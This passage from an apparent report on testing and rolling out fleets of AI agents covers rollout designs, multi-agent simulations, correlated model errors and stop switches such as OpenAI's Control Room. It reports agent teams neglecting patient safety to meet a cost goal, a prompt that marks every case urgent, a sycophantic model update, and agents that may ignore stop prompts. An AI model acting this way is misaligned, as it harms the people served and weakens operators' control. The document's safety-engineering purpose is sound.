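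Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace switchback experiments back to studies in the 1930s and 1940s that alternated the diets of dairy cows. They illustrate the method's main weakness, *carryover*, with a ride-hailing company that compares two rules for assigning drivers. The simple rule always sends the nearest driver, while the better one holds back drivers who will soon be needed elsewhere. Just after each switch, the drivers are still where the previous rule left them. This makes the simple rule look better than it is and the better rule look worse, so the experiment understates the difference between them.

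The usual remedy is to discard the data from a *burn-in period* after each switch. If the influence of the previous version decays exponentially with a time constant of one hour, only 5% of it remains after three hours, so an operator could use four-hour blocks and keep the last hour of each. Hu and Wager prove that, with carryover, halving the error of a plain switchback can take eight times as much data. Well-chosen burn-in periods and a suitable calculation reduce this to a little more than four times as much.

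The proof assumes that the influence of the system's past gradually fades, and it excludes effects that persist or accumulate. The earlier example of agents that retry failed payments shows how such effects can distort the test. Suppose the payment service freezes briefly while the fleet is on the new version. The agents then send 2,800 requests a second to a service that can process 1,000, so after an hour about 6.5 million requests are waiting. If the coin flip then selects the old version, the service has only 300 requests a second of spare capacity and needs six hours to clear the backlog. The payments that fail during those six hours would count against the old version. Notes that agents saved to memory under the new version also remain when the old one returns.

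Finding out how long carryover lasts takes further experiments, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of them. Even without carryover, evidence accumulates slowly. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that such a trial can yield many observations from few independent assignments. Two weeks of 12-hour blocks give 28 random assignments, whether the fleet completes a thousand tasks in that time or a hundred million. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against the method where switching is expensive or the system is changing rapidly.

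The result applies only to conditions that occurred during the trial. Hu and Wager warn, for example, against inferring a July effect from December data. The whole fleet also runs the new version during each block assigned to it. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed the fleet in the first such block, so a switchback is suitable only for a version that has passed a canary and whose actions the operator can undo.

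### Extrapolating from several shares

An operator can estimate the outcome of a full release by measuring the average outcome before a staged rollout and at each stage, fitting a curve to these measurements against the share of units updated, and reading off its value at 100%. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, describe how to do this without knowing which units affect which. Their example is a schedule that LinkedIn might use, with 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of users on the new version on successive days. If units affect one another only in simple ways, the average outcome is a polynomial in the share updated. The curve is a straight line if each unit's influence simply adds to the others', and quadratic if pairs of units have joint effects.

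Cortez and colleagues note that their assumption generally rules out thresholds. For example, harm per agent might be 2 + 4*q* until the share *q* reaches 40%, and then rise by a further 0.5 for every percentage point above that.

| Share on the new version | Actual harm per agent | Line through the results at 1%, 5% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
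| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 100% | 36 | 6 |

The first three results lie exactly on a straight line, so fitting a quadratic curve gives the same line. The operator's prediction from that line is too low by a factor of six, even though the line fits the results perfectly.

Noise is a problem even when the trend is smooth. According to *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024), extrapolating a polynomial of degree *β* from a maximum share *p* multiplies the variance by (*β*/*p*)^(2*β*). For a straight line and a maximum share of 25%, the factor is 16, so a measurement error of 0.1 becomes about 0.4. For a quadratic curve, the factor is 4,096, and the same error grows to 6.4. The paper's remedy is to run the stages within a chosen part of the population, where the share can go much closer to 100%. An operator could update one city in stages of 10%, 40%, 70% and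 100% while the other cities stay on the old version.

The operator can also take smaller steps late in the rollout and write down the expected harm before each one. Rings that grow tenfold each time make the last step by far the largest, and that is where thresholds are most likely to lie. In the example above, the operator would predict harm of 3.8 after a step from 25% to 45%, but it rises to 6.3, so the operator can stop with more than half of the fleet still on the old version.

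Rollout data can also reveal that interference exists, though not what its effects will be at full release. If agents don't affect one another, those on the old version should do equally well whether 1% or 25% of the others have been updated. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a general statistical test that uses the stages of a rollout and needs no theory of how the interference works. LinkedIn uses the test to screen all its marketplace experiments.

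Operators should also watch average performance across the whole fleet as an update rolls out. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses changes in overall performance during a rollout to tell when an A/B test might favour the wrong algorithm. The same check exposes the prompt that marks every case as urgent, because the average wait for all customers doesn't fall as more of the fleet uses it.

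### Causing the rare event on purpose

None of these methods helps if the harm depends on a blackout or a frozen service that doesn't occur during the trial. The operator then has to cause the event, or at least its effects. A *load test* sends a system as much work as the event would produce, and a *drill* stages the event itself, including how people respond.

Engineers can run a load test for the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars without using any cars. They can replay recorded requests for help to the remote staff at 6,000 an hour, the rate the full fleet would produce in a blackout. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting. The test has to reach the full rate because a lower one could miss the problem. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages before the one in December 2025.

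When the shared resource is divisible, the operator can shrink it instead of increasing the load. In the fleet that sends 700 payments a second to a service with a capacity of 1,000, a 1% canary sends 7 a second. Engineers can route those payments through a separate copy of the service limited to 10 a second, then freeze the copy for one minute. With the old version, 420 requests pile up and clear in 140 seconds, the same time the full fleet's backlog would take. With the new version, the agents send up to 28 requests a second and the copy never recovers. The test reveals a whole-fleet failure that the canary is too small to cause in the real service.

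This works only if somebody has identified the resource, and a small copy will show larger random swings than the real system. Real emergencies also combine several problems. A drill that only turned off the traffic lights in San Francisco would have left out the loss of mobile connectivity that Waymo partly blamed for its problems. People who expect a drill may respond faster than they would on an ordinary Saturday evening. Because the fleet keeps growing, a drill that went well with 300 cars is no evidence of how 1,000 would do.

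Researchers can stage an outage among simulated agents without endangering anyone. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two services, one that could do six jobs per round and one that could do two. After the larger service failed and recovered, the status report, which was two rounds out of date, still listed it as unavailable.

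GPT-6 Luna agents missed 61% of their deadlines under the basic instructions. A 69-word description of how the service might recover cut this to 7%. In another test, nine unfinished agents learned that one job had just succeeded at the larger service. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that recoveries last, all nine went there in all 24 groups. Six jobs succeeded and the smaller service stood idle, although the two services together could have done eight. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this problem, because the agent correctly found the service that had recovered.

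The crowding occurred because identical agents received identical information. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent in a group a different number, without telling the agents to use it. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this spread out the requests and increased the number of completed jobs.

### Simulating groups of AI agents

Simulations can also show how agents influence one another over time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it was part of a group. With all four models, the whole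 group still settled on one letter. Groups of up to 200 did the same.

The groups also developed preferences that single agents lacked. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory, choosing between Q and M, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But the agents' response to failed matches depended on which letters they had played. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. Over many interactions, such differences pushed entire groups towards the same letter.

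Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. Below a threshold number of these agents, the group stayed mixed, and above it everyone switched. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. It was as low as 2% for Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% for Llama 2. If agents on a new version behaved like the added agents, a canary release could change the whole fleet's behavior at the 2% threshold, while at 67% an operator could update more than half the fleet without seeing the switch.

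Two later studies gave agents more realistic work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model, one of five from Anthropic's Claude family. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

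In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The teams did worse on safety in both tasks, but the size of the gap was erratic:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Share of recommended articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
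| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that operators can't use tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave, and that a team's good result on one task doesn't show it will do well on another.

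In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The tasks exaggerate the problem somewhat, because earlier work had already found gaps in them and because missing more patients helped a team meet its other goal of spending less money.

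*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user. It compared each team with one coordinator agent that served all the users. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. In the computing task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

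Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the task, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a test with four agents would have given an operator little warning that most agents in a team of 16 would do nothing.

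The remedies varied between settings too. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded for 81% of urgent patients when they couldn't message one another, compared with 70% when they could. Stricter booking instructions raised the messaging team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. An operator therefore has to simulate the actual job with the instructions and number of agents it intends to use.

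### How well simulations predict real fleets

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) challenge the naming-game results, arguing that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that such contamination is a real concern but argues that it doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics, which differ from model to model. The cause matters to an operator if it affects whether agents would also converge at work. Agents that converge because they recognise the game may behave differently when the same situation arises among refund requests.

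Evidence from real agents is indirect. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network with over two million registered AI agents. The average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained diverse. Agents largely ignored feedback and hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and no lasting leaders or consensus emerged. This is very different from the laboratory result, in which 24 agents agreed on a letter, but it doesn't refute it, because Moltbook's agents had many different owners and no reward for agreeing. It suggests that an operator can't assume agents will converge just because many of them are in contact.

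Other checks compare simulated agents with people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups reproduced some human patterns of cooperation even though the individual agents followed different rules from people. A simulation can therefore match a group's past behaviour without matching how individuals make decisions, and may then fail when conditions change. These checks are often weak. Of 35 papers in the review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable.

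The most useful check would be to simulate a fleet of agents, deploy the same fleet, and compare the two. There seems to be no published study of this kind. In OpenAI's similar check on single conversations, the worst errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Those differences are likely to be greater for a fleet, because each agent's environment includes all the other agents.

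Before each stage of a rollout, operators can simulate the fleet with the update on the next share of agents, record the predicted load, error rate and number of messages between agents, and then compare these with the actual results. If a simulation has predicted three stages correctly, operators can place some trust in its prediction for the fourth, though it could still miss a threshold. Until then, operators have good reason to investigate any simulated failure and to run a drill even if the simulation succeeds.

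### Choosing a test

The last four rows of the table cover effects that no test before full release can be expected to reveal.

| Whole-fleet effect | Test most likely to reveal it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared staff or services run out in normal use | Update one whole group and give it only its proportional share of the resource | Nobody has identified the resource |
| They run out only in a rare event, such as a blackout | Load test at the full fleet's rate, or a drill with reduced capacity | The real event brings other problems with it |
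| The new version gains at the old version's expense | Switchback, or an experiment with whole groups | Lasting effects, or contact between groups |
| Harm rises steadily with the share | Measurements at several shares | Noise, which extrapolation magnifies |
| An overload outlasts its cause | Brief freeze of a scaled-down copy of the service | The copy lacks the real system's retries or queues |
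| All the agents make the same choice | Simulation with limited capacity, then one whole group | Simulated agents receive more varied information than real ones |
| Agents leave checks or decisions to one another | Simulation of the actual job with the intended number of agents | The task or team size differs from the real one |
| Agents adopt a new habit or pass on an instruction | Simulation with several mixes of versions, then a harmless marker planted in one closed group | Real agents have different contacts or longer memories |
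| A threshold in something indivisible, such as a whole stock market | None; small late steps can limit the damage | |
| Harm that builds up over months, for example as attackers adapt | None | |
| A reaction between the fleet and other companies' fleets | None, because the operator controls only its own | |
| An event that nobody has thought of | None | |

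## Running more than one version or model

Some fleet-wide effects don't show up in any test an operator can run before full release. The operator can limit the damage from some of them by running different software on different agents, so that a fault in one version leaves part of the fleet working. This costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and the benefit depends on which parts of the agents differ.

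### What to vary

Varying the agents in a fleet protects it only against faults in the parts that differ. If the retailer gives half of its 1,000 agents a separate system prompt, a careless edit to one prompt reaches only 500 agents, but a bad model update still reaches all 1,000.

The smallest useful difference is one version. CrowdStrike calls its latest sensor release N and the two before it N-1 and N-2. Mount Holyoke, an American college, keeps its computers on N-1 by default. CrowdStrike releases about ten ordinary sensor versions a year, so the college's computers usually run a version not much more than a month old. By then, other customers have probably encountered its most obvious faults.

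A fleet that runs entirely on the previous version (N-1) is just as uniform as one that runs entirely on the latest (N). It gets every change a month later, but still all at once. To make the fleet less uniform, the operator has to keep some machines on each version.

An older version can also contain long-standing faults. The flaw behind the July 2024 outage had been in CrowdStrike's sensor since February. If the company kept to its usual release schedule that year, the version two releases behind the latest (N-2) in mid-July dated from March or April, so machines running it had the flaw too.

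Changing the prompt or tools makes a bigger difference, but leaves the model's own weaknesses in place. Asking copies of one model to behave differently isn't reliable either. In experiments reported in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as a partner, but much worse at choosing a different one.

Two different models are more independent than two versions of the same model, especially if they come from different companies. But Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a different vendor is weak evidence of independence. Two vendors train their models differently but typically use much of the same public data, and an operator may connect both models to the same tools and documents.

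| What differs | Faults that reach only part of the fleet | Faults that can still reach all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Version (N and N-1) | A defect introduced in the newest version | An older defect, or a change that ignores version settings |
| Prompt or tools | A careless edit or a broken tool in one group | A model update, or a weakness in the model |
| Model, from the same company | A bad update to one model | A fault in the provider's servers or filters, or habits from shared training |
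| Model, from different companies | A bad change by one provider | An input that misleads both models, or a fault in software that the operator uses with both |

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority result. In a split fleet, each unit runs only one version, but both methods work best when the versions fail on different occasions.

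Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

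Each program was very reliable by itself. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers examined all occurred at both universities. One possible reason is that testing removes individual slips and leaves mistakes in the parts of the problem that everybody finds hard. If so, better testing makes each version more reliable but the remaining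 faults more alike.

Knight and Leveson tested one small program and concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it never works.

Ghanem explains the overlap with a model that goes back to the researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose 2% of requests are hard. Each of two AI models gets half of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other, and makes no other mistakes. Each model is then wrong on 1% of requests. If the mistakes fell at random among all requests, both models would be wrong on 0.01%. But both are wrong on a quarter of the hard requests, which is 0.5% of the total and 50 times as many. In general, if *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) are the chances that each model fails on input *x*, the chance that both fail is

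average of *f*₁ × average of *f*₂ + covariance of *f*₁ and *f*₂

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both, even if the two developers have never been in contact.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

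That is a smaller excess than the students', but it doesn't show that AI agents are more varied, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for most of the predicted figure. The programs written in Rust failed together on 419 tests, compared with a prediction of about 5. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several companies' agents.

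Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed on only 419 tests, because two ordinary programs can outvote a very bad one. But when two programs make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

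Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured which differences matter most. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They then compared the improvement from voting among three programs with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

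| Factor | Share of the possible gain when it was the same in all three programs | Share when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped much more than changing the prompt. Even the best pair of models achieved only 59% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, and a strange input is a likely trigger for a fleet-wide failure. The study used contest problems and left out the largest commercial models, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current fleet.

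### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was about 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

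Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average ones, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and 5 on the second. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two.

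Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that allows for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

One study compared 130 models using a similarity score that is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

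Newer models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The paper also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs had predicted. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the official answers would also look like a shared failure.

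Other results suggest that better models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But in the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weak ones from the same company. Whether better models become more alike probably depends on the task.

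The retailer could measure how often two models make the same mistakes by giving both the same 10,000 old refund requests. If each model gets 1% wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one request. If half of one model's mistakes are shared by the other, both will be wrong on about 50. The set should include plenty of unusual requests, since ordinary ones may make the models look more independent than they are.

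All of these studies gave different models the same task, so they measure how models respond to the same input. They provide much less evidence about whether different models change at the same time. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, did not change Claude or Gemini. Running a second company's model is therefore probably better protection against a bad update than against a misleading message that works on both models.

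### A fleet in two halves

Suppose each model has a 1% chance per day of a fault that stops every agent using it. The retailer can run all 1,000 agents on one model, or 500 on each of two models.

| Arrangement | Days a year when all agents fail | Days a year when exactly half fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.7 | 0 |
| Two models, independent failures | 0.04, or about once in 27 years | 7.2 |
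| Two models, half of each one's failures shared | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The average agent fails on 1% of days in every case. If the two models fail independently, all agents fail on 0.01% of days (1% × 1%). If the second model fails on half of the days when the first one does, all agents fail on 0.5% of days (1% × 50%). Adding the second model then halves the number of days without any working agents, compared with a hundredfold reduction if failures were independent.

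Even a small overlap in failures removes most of the theoretical benefit. If the models share 10% of their failures, all the agents fail together ten times as often as they would if failures were independent. Chen's correlations of 0.53 and 0.46, if they applied to daily faults like these, would mean that the models share about 53% and 46% of their failures. Replacing a second model from the same company with one from another would then reduce the time when all the agents are down by only about a quarter of a day a year. The reduction would probably be much larger for faults caused by a provider's own updates.

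Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to work out how often three models all fail together. Suppose each model fails on 1% of days and shares half of its failures with each of the others. All three might fail together on 0.5% of days. Or they might never all fail together, if model A shares half of its failures with B and the other half with C, and B and C share their remaining failures with each other. Chen proves that correlations between pairs are not enough to tell such cases apart, so an operator has to count how often all the models fail at once.

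The remaining agents also need enough capacity for the extra work. If the fleet has *m* equal groups and one fails, each of the others has to handle 1/(*m* − 1) more than usual. With two groups, the other handles double its normal load. If agents can handle only 20% more, the fleet would need six groups, and few operators could maintain six models.

The Ethereum blockchain shows why the size of each group matters. Its computers run several separately written programs, called clients, and about two-thirds of the network has to agree before a transaction becomes final. On 4 December 2025, shortly after a network upgrade, a bug disabled nearly all the computers running one client, Prysm (Data Always, 2025, *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*). Participation fell to 75% (Patrick, *What broke Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade?*), but the network kept making transactions final.

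Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* says that the variety of clients helped. A faulty client with more than a third of the network, it explains, would have stopped transactions from becoming final for a time, and one with more than two-thirds could have made invalid transactions final. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* describes an earlier failure in which no transactions became final for nearly an hour. Prysm was running on 37.6% of the computers, which is consistent with the one-third limit, though there may have been other causes.

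### Objections and replies

Every extra version adds work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have greatly reduced this cost. But somebody still has to test and maintain each version. With two models and three prompts, the retailer has six combinations to check. If it needs 42,700 canary tasks to detect a small rise in errors on one model, it needs about twice as many to check two models separately. It can save effort by varying only the component it most fears will fail.

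An older version may also have security holes that attackers know about. Mount Holyoke reports that CrowdStrike advises customers to stay within N-2 to keep their warranty against break-ins. The best response is to delay new features but not security fixes, which works only if the vendor still issues fixes for the older version. CrowdStrike offers a slower track, with releases in June and December that it supports for 12 months. The retailer can add an urgent filter to both halves of its AI agent fleet, but the filter is then another change that reaches every agent.

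Having two versions can even help an attacker, who needs to find a weakness in only one of them. If each version runs on half the fleet and new conversations are assigned at random, someone with a refund trick that works on only one version has an 87.5% chance of reaching that version within three tries.

A second model may also be worse at the job. If the retailer's agents handle 1,000 requests a day, and the best model gets 1% wrong and the next best 2%, moving half of the requests to the second model adds about 1,800 wrong refunds a year. In return, if half of the failures affect both models, the retailer avoids about two days a year without any agents. That is probably not worthwhile for refunds, which can usually wait a day, but it could be for an ambulance dispatch service.

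A majority vote among models isn't reliably more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting did not always select the correct answer. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found no combination of models that beat their best one.

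Ross and colleagues point out that each company has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that some common objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, such as hiring or lending, fail and that the rest are not decisive. Their argument is mainly about whether people get fair opportunities, so it doesn't settle how many agents an operator can tolerate losing at once.

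The retailer could instead give the second model only 10% of the work. This would add one wrong refund a day rather than five, and would still keep the retailer's prompts and tools working with both models. The 100 agents on the second model could not replace the other 900, but the retailer could start more copies if the second provider had enough capacity.

Finally, different versions can cause faults when they interact, as when a new driver on old firmware crashed machines in Azure. Suppose a newer version of the retailer's agent marks a refund "approved, awaiting photo" in the shared notes. An older version that recognises only the word "approved" pays it immediately. Each version works correctly alone, so separate tests would miss the problem. With two versions there are four possible kinds of handover, counting those between agents on the same version, and with four versions there are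 16. The retailer can test these handovers, or avoid most of them by assigning each customer to one version until the case is closed. Assigning customers this way also stops them from trying the same trick on the other half of the fleet.

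## Stopping and reversing a bad update

Some faults go undetected through every stage of a rollout. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 customer-service agents handles two million requests a day and finishes moving to a new version in September. The new version misreads the current date whenever the month has two digits, so on 1 October the agents start granting refunds after the deadline has passed. If this happens on one request in 50, the fleet pays about 28 wrong refunds a minute until somebody stops it.

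### Where the time goes

Four delays determine the damage. *Detection* lasts until a person or program notices the fault, *decision* until somebody orders a halt, *delivery* until the order has reached every agent, and *restoration* until the agents are working again on a good version. If the fleet takes *r* wrong actions a minute, the total before the halt is

*r* × (detection + decision + delivery/2)

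Only half the delivery time counts because, if the order reaches the agents at an even rate, the average agent gets it halfway through.

| What the operator improves | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Wrong refunds before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5,420 |
| Delivery only | 2 hours | 1 hour | 35 seconds | 5,010 |
| Decision only | 2 hours | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 3,780 |
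| Detection only | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,500 |
| All three | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 35 seconds | 450 |

A nearly instant stop switch prevents only about 400 wrong refunds if three hours have already passed. Faster detection helps most here, and the 28 wrong refunds in the first minute are enough data to detect the fault. To do so, the operator needs a program that compares each refund with the purchase date in a separate record. Without one, the operator may not learn of the fault until an accountant checks a sample.

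While replacing a bad version, an operator can either stop the agents or leave them running. If the agents stop for four hours, they pay no further wrong refunds, but 333,000 requests pile up, and a fleet with 20% spare capacity needs another 20 hours to catch up. If the agents keep running while the operator replaces the bad version at a steady rate over the four hours, customers get their answers, but the fleet pays about 3,300 more wrong refunds. OpenAI left GPT-4o running in April 2025 during a rollback that took about a day. CrowdStrike did not have this choice because its customers' machines could not start.

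### Automatic halts

A program can cut the decision time to almost nothing by halting the agents when a measurement reaches a threshold. Suppose the agents normally grant one late refund a minute as a permitted exception. If these exceptions arrive at random, a threshold of five a minute would cause about five false alarms a day, while a threshold of ten would cause about one every 17 years. The date fault would reach either threshold within a minute. Real exceptions bunch together, for instance after a postal strike, so the operator should also check the threshold against past records.

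*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the US agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends writing down in advance what error rates are acceptable, who responds to a problem, and who takes over if it grows. It also says teams may need an automatic breaker or an emergency stop button during a rollout.

People still have to judge unclear cases, which can take hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a time limit on these judgments in the company's research. Once monitoring picks up worrying activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most companies would probably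 keep discussing an uncertain case instead of pausing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

### A stop switch outside the agents

An operator could tell its agents to stop by changing their system prompt, but a malfunctioning agent may ignore the new text. A more dependable method is to cut off something the agents need to work, such as access to the payment service or to the model itself.

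OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a switch of this kind. It is a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
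3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

The figure covers only the delivery of the order. Detection and a human decision could take an hour under the August rules, about 100 times as long. In the clearest cases no human decision is needed, because jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use frontier models, including training, evaluation and data processing. The company has separate procedures for the models it offers to the public, so the figure doesn't show how fast it could halt a customer's fleet. Cutting off a model's output also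 may not stop a program that an agent has already started, such as a script that deletes files one by one.

If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it lose access to their models until it works again. This is sensible when the main danger is a model that nobody can stop and losing access mainly delays research. In a fleet of agents that dispatch ambulances, the same design would let one fault in the stop switch disable every agent.

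### Old settings, reduced service or no service

Software can also reject a bad update automatically. After its outages in 2025, Cloudflare reviewed how its critical products handle data they can't use. Where possible, they now *fail stale*, rejecting the new configuration and keeping the last one that worked. If there is no usable old copy, a product either *fails open* and continues with reduced function, or *fails closed* and stops. If the bot-detection file that crashed the network in November 2025 arrived today, the software would keep using the previous file or, without one, let traffic through unscored.

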